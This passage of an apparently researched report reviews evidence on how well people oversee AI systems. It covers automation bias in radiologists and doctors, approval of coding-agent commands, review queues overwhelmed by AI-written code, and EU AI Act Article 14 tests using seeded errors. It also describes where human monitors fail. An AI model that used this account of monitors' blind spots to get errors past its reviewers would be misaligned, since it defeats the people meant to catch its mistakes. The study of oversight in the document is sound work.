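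In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either with or without time pressure. Those under pressure had one timer for the session and another that prompted them to finish each puzzle. They followed more wrong advice, and answered faster, when they saw the advice before answering than in the other conditions. This pattern did not appear without time pressure. Asking people to answer first may therefore protect them most when time is short, although the extra step is also hardest to fit in then.

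In the other experiment, with 159 people, the timers switched on and off every five minutes. People's behaviour changed when the timers first appeared but changed little when they were removed. Researchers who alternate hurried and unhurried trials with the same people may therefore underestimate the effect of time pressure. Operators might also carry hurried habits into quieter periods, though a 20-minute session can't show how long such habits last.

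Some people consistently relied on the AI more than others. In both experiments, Swaroop and colleagues could predict how often people would follow wrong advice in the second half from their behavior in the first. In an exploratory analysis of people who got the random mixture, only those who relied on the AI less did better with it than both people without it and the AI alone. If the difference in reliance lasts longer than one session, an employer could use a few seeded errors to find the operators who most need practice.

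Time pressure can increase or decrease reliance on an AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people answered before seeing the advice, and the effect depended on the task and on when the pressure began. Someone short of time can save effort by accepting the advice unread or by keeping their first answer.

### Reasons written by language models

Earlier evidence on written reasons is mixed. Of the 29 results that Fok and Weld collected, seven involved written reasons, and in four of those the explanations helped the person and the AI do better together than either did alone. None of the 18 results with highlighted or ranked features showed this benefit. Written reasons can point a reader to evidence, but they can also merely be arguments for an answer, as the explanations for the law school questions were. A language model can write a fluent argument of this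 kind for almost any answer.

Reading explanations takes time, and people who check a language model's work may have very little of it for each item. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check how a language model had marked 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The experts had a sample solution and the marks. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating, and they wanted more insight into how the model decided.

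Adding a written reason to each mark might have met that wish, but the experts would have had to read it within the same 15 seconds. By Lage and colleagues' estimates, two additional concepts could take up 12 of those seconds. Reasons might work better if experts read them only for doubtful cases. Faas and colleagues held the workshops to collect ideas for better displays, so the workshops offer little evidence on how many marking errors the experts would have caught with or without reasons.

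The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments, mostly with AI that doesn't generate text or images. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

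In October 2026, the same researchers published a successor that covers only generative AI, which includes language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

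Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is more encouraging than most of the individual experiments, but it doesn't show that people understood the explanations. When an AI is better than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its advice will usually raise their scores, and these gains were larger when the AI was better than the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the work between people and AI as a way to outperform the better of the two, and report no similar benefit from explanations.

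The comparison is also across studies, so the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as the task or the participants. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and want controlled experiments to test the result. Their measure of performance combines speed, accuracy and creative quality, so a larger gain does not necessarily mean that people caught more of the AI's errors.

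## Clinicians and programmers checking AI output, 2021 to 2026

Few people in the explanation experiments did the task for a living. A radiologist has years of training and a patient to protect, and might notice bad advice that a lay participant would accept. Several research groups have tested this by giving clinicians wrong advice. Software companies have also begun to publish data on how programmers supervise coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code with little human help.

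### Radiologists with a wrong rating on the screen

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

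| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital that tested the aid only on cases the aid got right would have concluded that experience made no difference.

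RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The group had only five people, so the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy on these cases is wide, from about 34% to 57%. They still did clearly better than the inexperienced group, whose interval runs from about 10% to 29%.

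Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have done without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the percentages directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Its 30% error rate was probably higher than a hospital would accept, which may have made the radiologists more wary of its suggestions.

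*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's marks and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. Experience seems to have protected this last group completely, but nine readers are too few to establish that it generally does.

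### An explanation that pointed at the wrong thing

In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians recover from bad advice. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had made systematically biased. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the models' predictions.

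Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The models changed this as follows:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations appeared to recover about 2 points of the loss from the biased model, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect.

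University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This is a weaker clue than the wall in the maze experiments, because a model can rely on the wrong part of an X-ray and still give the right diagnosis. Clinicians who noticed the clue would still have had to make the diagnosis themselves.

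Suppose a model works normally for most patients but is biased for some. These figures suggest that, without explanations, it lowers overall accuracy once it is biased for more than about 20% of patients (2.9 ÷ 14.2). With explanations, the limit is about 33% (4.4 ÷ 13.5). Both limits are based on uncertain estimates, and the calculation treats every misdiagnosis as equally serious.

### Wrong advice from language models

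Training in AI doesn't appear to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received recommendations without errors, while the other received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

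The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The doctors had more than 12 minutes for each case, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the loss. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, which suggests a larger loss among those who read the bad advice.

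However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice, so part of the gap comes from the second group missing out on good advice rather than from harm caused by the errors.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026) reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training again faced planted errors in three of six cases. Half saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light showing how much to trust each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light came from three other language models, so these doctors received a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful. The traffic light would help less with errors that all the models share.

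Written explanations had mixed effects on radiologists. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, 12.2 points above the group without AI and 7.2 above the group that saw only a diagnosis.

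Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but their figures on wrong advice give little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those that came without it. The reasoning may instead have made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses, and the model was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%).

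When the first choice on the ranked list was wrong, radiologists followed it 80.0% of the time. The list may have looked like evidence that the model had already considered the alternatives, although such lists are meant to keep doctors from settling on one answer too early. These percentages come from very few cases, since the model made only four errors with step-by-step reasoning and listed a wrong first choice only seven times.

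Advice can also matter less to experts. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a language model helped less experienced doctors but did not help specialists.

Doctors in ordinary practice may also copy AI output less than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessments from the notes of those who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial included no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

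### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Clinicians often make the opposite mistake with an older aid, the drug safety alert. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the hospital's software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose that is too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies of these alerts and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them.

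Doctors override alerts partly because most of them are useless, so high override rates may not be good evidence of human control for a regulator, even though they show that clinicians don't simply obey the computer. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined more than 157,000 alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Clinicians had overridden about 53% of them, and after checking patients' charts, the researchers judged only 53% of the overrides appropriate. In a later study of hospital inpatients, the same group found that clinicians overrode 73% of alerts and that about 60% of the overrides were appropriate.

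The outpatient study found large differences between types of alert. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides. For every 100 alerts of each type, this works out as:

| | Allergy alerts | Kidney alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 77 | 78 |
| Overridden appropriately | 71 | 9 |
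| Overridden inappropriately | 6 | 69 |

Someone who saw only the override rates would have thought that clinicians handled the two types equally well.

Even the 92% doesn't show that anyone read the allergy alerts. If 92 out of 100 alerts are pointless, a clinician who dismisses them all unread will be right 92% of the time. To learn whether clinicians can tell useful alerts from useless ones, researchers would also have to judge the alerts that clinicians accepted, and calculate *d′*. Reducing pointless alerts is mainly the hospital's job, since it can switch off the ones that rarely matter. Telling doctors to pay closer attention would slow down every prescription and catch few errors.

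### Colonoscopy after AI

Operators can reject an aid's bad advice only if they can still do enough of the task themselves. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that they would lose this ability, and a Polish study published in 2025 reported signs of that loss.

Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on the video during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they still did some without AI, depending on the date.

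In the three months before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Lost skill may not explain the drop in detection, however. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused it. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Even with the AI's help, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first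 period. This could reflect lost skill, a busier clinic or a healthier group of patients.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may still have known how to search but become used to waiting for the AI's marks. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers using an unfamiliar programming library. Those who worked with AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. These developers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one, but the result for an employer is similar if they later have to check code written by AI.

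### Approving an agent's commands

Programmers who use a coding agent can supervise it by approving each command before it runs. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, worked this way by default until August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate may be reasonable. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous, and two users each reject 3% of the safe ones. If the first user also rejects every dangerous command and the second approves them all, their approval rates are 96.9% and 97.0%.

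Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The design is close to a first-failure test, and its very large sample gives a margin of error of only about 2 percentage points. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so they may have been less careful than real users. The fall from 17% to 5% resembles Mackworth's vigilance decrement, although people who got through 50 prompts may also have been quick clickers from the start. Anthropic published the study to support replacing the prompts with the automatic check.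 It did not report how often the testers or the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so their judgement can't be fully compared.

### Interrupting an agent at work

Users can also let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people moved towards this approach as they gained experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the point where the agent stops.)

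Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. Another possible explanation is that users who no longer approve each command have to interrupt to stop actions they would previously have rejected at a prompt. People who keep using the product for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

Many interruptions happen for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classified the reasons, and the company could only partly check the classifications because of users' privacy.

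The time available to intervene also varies widely. A command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can press a key, so only requiring approval beforehand can stop it. A bad design decision may do no harm until the code goes into use days later. Such a decision is easier to reverse but can be harder to notice.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace where errors entered 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error entered after 18% of the run, and the typical gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run, which would be about half an hour in a 45-minute run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but the agents seldom acted on it.

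Someone who watched only for a visible failure would thus have stepped in very late, however quickly they reacted, but might have caught many of the errors sooner by reading the whole record. Wang and colleagues didn't test any human readers, though, and evidence is easier to find in a long record when the reader already knows the run failed.

### Errors that arrive faster than anyone can read

Most software companies also have a later check. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it joins the main code. This works only if colleagues can review changes as fast as they arrive.

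Suppose a reviewer can read eight changes a day properly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where work arrives at random and some changes take longer than others, the average time until a review is finished is:

average delay = 1 ÷ (changes the reviewer can read per day − changes arriving per day)

The delay is half a day when six changes arrive each day and two days when seven and a half arrive. If 16 arrive and the reviewer can read only eight, the queue grows by eight every day and the delay keeps growing with it. The reviewer then has to let changes wait, skim them or leave some unread. If careful reading catches 70% of errors, a reviewer who reads a random half of the changes will catch 35%. Choosing the riskiest changes to read would improve on that.

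He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

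The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total had tripled, the numbers changed even more than the percentages. For every 100 changes at the start, the later figures are roughly:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a comment | 39 | 65 |
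| Approved by a person without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The company used automated review to compensate, and it covered 84% of changes by the end.

Code quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed about the same, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The automated reviews may have caught the errors, or human reviewers may never have caught many. But engineers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and He and colleagues point out that these measures miss some defects and the growing difficulty of maintaining the code. The company was also an unusually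 favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

An approval without a comment is particularly hard to interpret. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may not have opened the file. A comment is clearer evidence that the reviewer read at least some of the code, but a reviewer can comment on a variable's name and miss a security flaw two lines below.

Bodkin and colleagues make the same objection to using intervention rates as a measure of oversight at AI companies. An engineer who understands the code may intervene to correct it, but one who doesn't may also intervene, by telling the agent to try again after the program crashes. To test understanding directly, they propose that independent auditors select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If the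 team couldn't explain the work, its development would stop until they could.

Nobody has yet shown that such audits catch more errors. The proposal also gives teams time to prepare, because the auditors choose what to examine and then schedule a meeting where the team explains it. A team that approved code without reading it could study it before the meeting and pass.

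## Turning the legal duty of human oversight into a test, 2021 to 2026

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for AI uses that could seriously harm people, such as sorting job applicants. For other uses, software companies can mostly decide how closely people check AI output. The European Commission proposed the rule in April 2021 as part of the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

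### What Article 14 requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider of a "high-risk" system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each could be tested with measures that researchers already use, including seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among real ones:

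| What the person must be able to do | What a test could measure |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice malfunctions | Share of seeded errors noticed |
| Stay aware of automation bias | How much more often people miss errors with the aid than without it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanation absorption when the decision is due |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Correct and needless overrides |
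| Stop the system safely | Time from the first sign of an error until the system is in a safe state |

Only the left column is law. Article 14 sets no time limit, no minimum share of errors that people must catch, and no test. A stop button that takes a minute to work might satisfy the wording of the fifth item, even on a machine that can injure someone in two seconds. To object, a regulator would have to argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a machine with such a button.

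The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. If each reviewer misses 30% of false matches and the two judge independently, both miss only 9%. But if the second reviewer usually agrees with the first, the figure stays close to 30%. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews did no better than individuals, so it matters whether the second check is really separate.

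### Postponed to 2027 and 2028

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and education. For AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely without meeting Article 14.

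The delay is partly because technical standards are late. A system that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so most providers will probably treat the standard as the real requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. The remaining standards could still include a test, as could the guidelines that the Commission must issue on applying Article 14.

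### Does the duty make bad systems look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that laws like this can do harm. He said the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect, and that requiring it anyway makes flawed systems seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the official who is supposed to catch the mistakes. As Sterz and colleagues summarise his proposal, institutions should have evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

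The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes cases that fit the argument in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could override the software, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated demands for welfare repayments, but their targets rewarded them for the number of notices they sent.

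Such cases show that a formal power to override can be useless, but the EDPS chose them as examples of failure, so they are little help in estimating how often oversight fails. Experimental results are more mixed. Participants in the vehicle task overrode nearly three-quarters of the wrong advice, while the testers who approved commands for Claude Code stopped fewer than one dangerous command in seven. Green's first step is therefore too strong as a general claim about people, but his proposal doesn't depend on it, because such varied results are a good reason to test each system.

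### Why awareness of bias is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the second item on Article 14's list, which concerns automation bias. They believe it is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in the Act's drafting history to explain why the Act names only this one.

The rule puts the duty on the provider, but automation bias arises at the deployer, which decides how many cases each person handles and how much time they get. A provider can warn about the bias in the manual but may have no influence over workload or time. Another article requires deployers to choose competent, trained people and support them, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together to require deployers to deal with the causes they control as well.

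Proving a violation would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. A person can also be fully aware of automation bias and still follow wrong advice, as many of the AI-trained doctors in Pakistan probably did. A court could look for the bias itself, but one bad decision is weak evidence of it. If people miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time without an aid and 50% of the time with one, a person who misses it once with the aid might well have missed it unaided. Showing bias convincingly would require comparing many decisions, preferably in an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that to be too expensive for most legal disputes, and think courts will rely on experts who review the working conditions and records.

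A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, but picking one more woman would make the rates equal. The person overseeing the system might reasonably see no unfairness in such small numbers, and EU discrimination law doesn't depend on the provider's 80% rule.

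They suggest the harmonised standards refer to current research on automation bias. That would help, though a provider could comply by citing the research in its manual. They also mention testing each oversight arrangement for bias, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose the cost on every high-risk system.

### When the four conditions hold

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but think oversight can work. They say it reduces risk when the person overseeing the system has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They argue that the first three together make someone morally responsible for the outcome, and summarize their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

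The conditions help explain why oversight failed. The Polish advisers lacked causal power whenever a manager forbade overrides. The Robodebt staff could have stopped a wrong notice, but their targets gave them a different aim. Self-control includes being able to stay attentive, and Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing self-driving vehicles when so little happens that a normal person's mind will wander. On this view, an employer who creates such a job can't put all the blame on the worker.

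This responds to the claim that oversight cannot work, but it doesn't provide the evidence Green demands, because it doesn't show that any particular hospital or bank meets the conditions. The conditions are also matters of degree. A radiologist with a working override, good information and the best intentions will still miss some errors, and the definition doesn't specify how many misses are too many, which we can judge only by counting them.

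### Sensitivity, with a deadline

Markus Langer, a psychologist at the University of Freiburg, and colleagues proposed in 2024 that researchers analyse oversight with signal detection theory. The aid's errors are the signals. A correct override is a hit, and a needless override is a false alarm. Sensitivity is then:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. If operators override 60% of the aid's errors and 10% of its good advice, *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5.

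Suppose that three in ten of the correct overrides take effect after the deadline. Operators then stop only 42% of the errors in time, z falls to −0.20, and *d′* falls to about 1.1. They recognise errors as well as before, but the lower *d′* also reflects how slowly they act. If the tester also ignores late needless overrides, and three in ten needless overrides are late, the false-alarm rate falls to 7% and *d′* is about 1.3. A test report should therefore state whether late needless overrides count as false alarms, and give *d′* both with and without the deadline.

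A single *d′* can also hide large differences in behaviour. The table compares two operators over 1,000 decisions, 20 of which the aid gets wrong:

| | Reluctant to override | Quick to override |
|---|---|---|
| Errors overridden | 60% | 90% |
| Good advice overridden | 10% | 40% |
| *d′* | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Errors missed | 8 | 2 |
| Needless overrides | 98 | 392 |

The first operator would be dangerous in a job where a miss could kill someone, while the second would make most aids pointless. Anyone who reports *d′* should report both rates too.

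The formula also gives no usable score for someone who catches every error, because z of 100% is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

### One complete test

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its radiologists can oversee an aid that looks for bleeding on head scans and marks the area that led to its conclusion. An emergency team acts on the aid's conclusion after ten minutes unless a radiologist overrides it. A test could go like this:

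1. **Define the errors.** Specialists choose old scans for which later examinations have settled the diagnosis. They decide beforehand which of the aid's conclusions count as wrong.
2. **Choose representative operators.** The hospital draws 50 radiologists at random from everyone who will use the aid, including junior doctors on night shifts.
3. **Reproduce the workload.** Each radiologist reads 200 scans over several simulated shifts, with the usual phone calls and other work.
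4. **Seed errors at a realistic rate.** The aid is normally wrong on 2% of scans, so each person meets four errors. Some are missed bleeds and others are false alarms by the aid, copied from mistakes it has really made.
5. **Enforce the deadline.** After ten minutes the simulated emergency team acts, and any later override counts as late.
6. **Ask what people understood.** As soon as the radiologist decides, or when the time runs out, the screen goes blank and a question appears that only the explanation can answer. This is a freeze probe tied to the deadline. Questions follow every error and a random selection of the other scans.
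7. **Include a control group.** Half the radiologists, chosen at random, see the aid's conclusion without its explanation and answer the same questions.
8. **Report results by operator.** The report gives each person's correct, late and needless overrides as well as the averages.

After a late question, the scan reappears so that the radiologist can still override the aid. The question may prompt some of these late overrides, but it cannot prompt a timely one.

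The control group shows how many questions people can answer by guessing or by reading the scan themselves. If it gets 40% right and the other group gets 70%, the explanation has supplied half of what was left to learn:

explanation absorption, corrected for guessing = (70% − 40%) ÷ (100% − 40%) = 50%

Each group meets 100 errors. The group with explanations might produce these results:

| | Overridden in time | Overridden late | Not overridden |
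|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the question correctly | 35 | 14 | 9 |
| Answered it wrongly | 7 | 4 | 31 |

More time would help mainly with the 18 late overrides. The largest group of failures is the 31 errors that radiologists did not override and could not answer the question about. For those, the hospital should look at the display or the workload. Radiologists accepted another nine errors despite answering the question correctly. These need a different remedy, because the radiologists may have found the explanation convincing or feared the consequences of overruling the aid.

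Experts would have to do some of the same work for a court case about automation bias, but here they do it once, before any patient is at risk.

### Rare errors

Even this fairly large test gives imprecise results. The timely override rate of 42% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, and the margin for the difference between the two groups is about 14 points. The explanation could easily prevent one error in ten without the test detecting it. Proving a very low failure rate would take thousands of operators, as it would for pilots.

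Individual scores are even less reliable. A radiologist who catches 60% of errors in the long run will catch all four in the test 13% of the time, and one or none 18% of the time, so ranking staff by these scores would be close to random.

Seeding more errors to solve this can inflate the results, because people report errors more readily when errors are common. A test in which one case in ten is wrong could make an operator with a *d′* of 2 look more than four times as good as in a job where one in a hundred is wrong. A hospital could still run a second session with many errors to find radiologists who need more training, as long as nobody quotes the results as expected performance on the job.

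A test of human oversight could also spread its seeded errors over months of ordinary work. Airport security does something similar with Threat Image Projection, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends as a model. The system inserts pictures of fictional weapons into real X-ray images of bags at unpredictable times, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed the item. This keeps screeners attentive and produces a record for each person. The immediate message also prevents harm, because screeners learn that the item was fictional before they act on it.

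Permanent seeding raises the number of errors people meet at work, which should make them more willing to report real ones. But it would also lead them to override correct advice more often. If the operator with a *d′* of 2 switches from the best strategy for one error in a hundred cases to the best strategy for one in ten, needless overrides rise from about 5 to nearly 180 in every 10,000 cases. Threat Image Projection also tests whether screeners see a weapon, not whether they reject wrong advice. To test that with a decision aid, the hospital would have to insert whole cases with a false conclusion and a matching explanation, and make sure that none could reach a real patient's record.

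### When people know it is a test

The radiologists in the simulated shifts know someone is watching them. Pilots handled emergencies better when they expected them, and radiologists who expect errors will probably look harder for them. Results from an announced test are therefore best treated as an upper limit on how well radiologists would perform in ordinary work.

Hiding test errors in ordinary work reduces this problem. Operators should know that errors will be planted, but not when. An auditor can also compare operators' behaviour on test days and other days. If operators open most of the necessary images during the test but far fewer the following week, the test result doesn't reflect normal work.

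The stakes for operators also affect their results. Someone who could lose their job over one missed error has good reason to override anything doubtful. This will raise both their hit rate and their number of needless overrides, but *d′* may not change. The EDPS warns against making operators scapegoats for system failures, and a test used mainly to punish people would also measure oversight badly.

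### Override rates and reading times can be gamed

Many organisations will prefer to use the records they already have, most commonly to measure how often people disagree with the system. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. They may have been approving whatever it recommended, but as with the approval rate for Claude Code's commands, the rate alone isn't enough to tell whether they caught the system's mistakes.

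The figure becomes even less informative once it is a target. If managers require staff to override at least 5% of recommendations, staff can meet the quota by rejecting a few harmless ones. If staff must keep each file open for 30 seconds, they can answer email until the time is up. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check time stamps for signs of inattention. This can expose someone who approves a 40-page file in two seconds, but a plausible time doesn't prove that anyone read the file.

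A test with seeded errors is harder to game, because operators have to tell the errors apart from good advice. Organisations can still rig it. A provider might choose obvious errors or use the same ones in training, and a deployer might put its best people on duty. The EDPS wants regular external audits of how far operators depend on a system. If an audit uses seeded errors, the auditor should choose the errors, keep them secret and pick the shifts.

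The EDPS describes an experiment on hiring and lending decisions that the European Commission's research centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Auditors would miss this problem if they planted only factual errors in a test, so they should also include recommendations that are unfair by a standard they have set beforehand.

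### What guidance already covers

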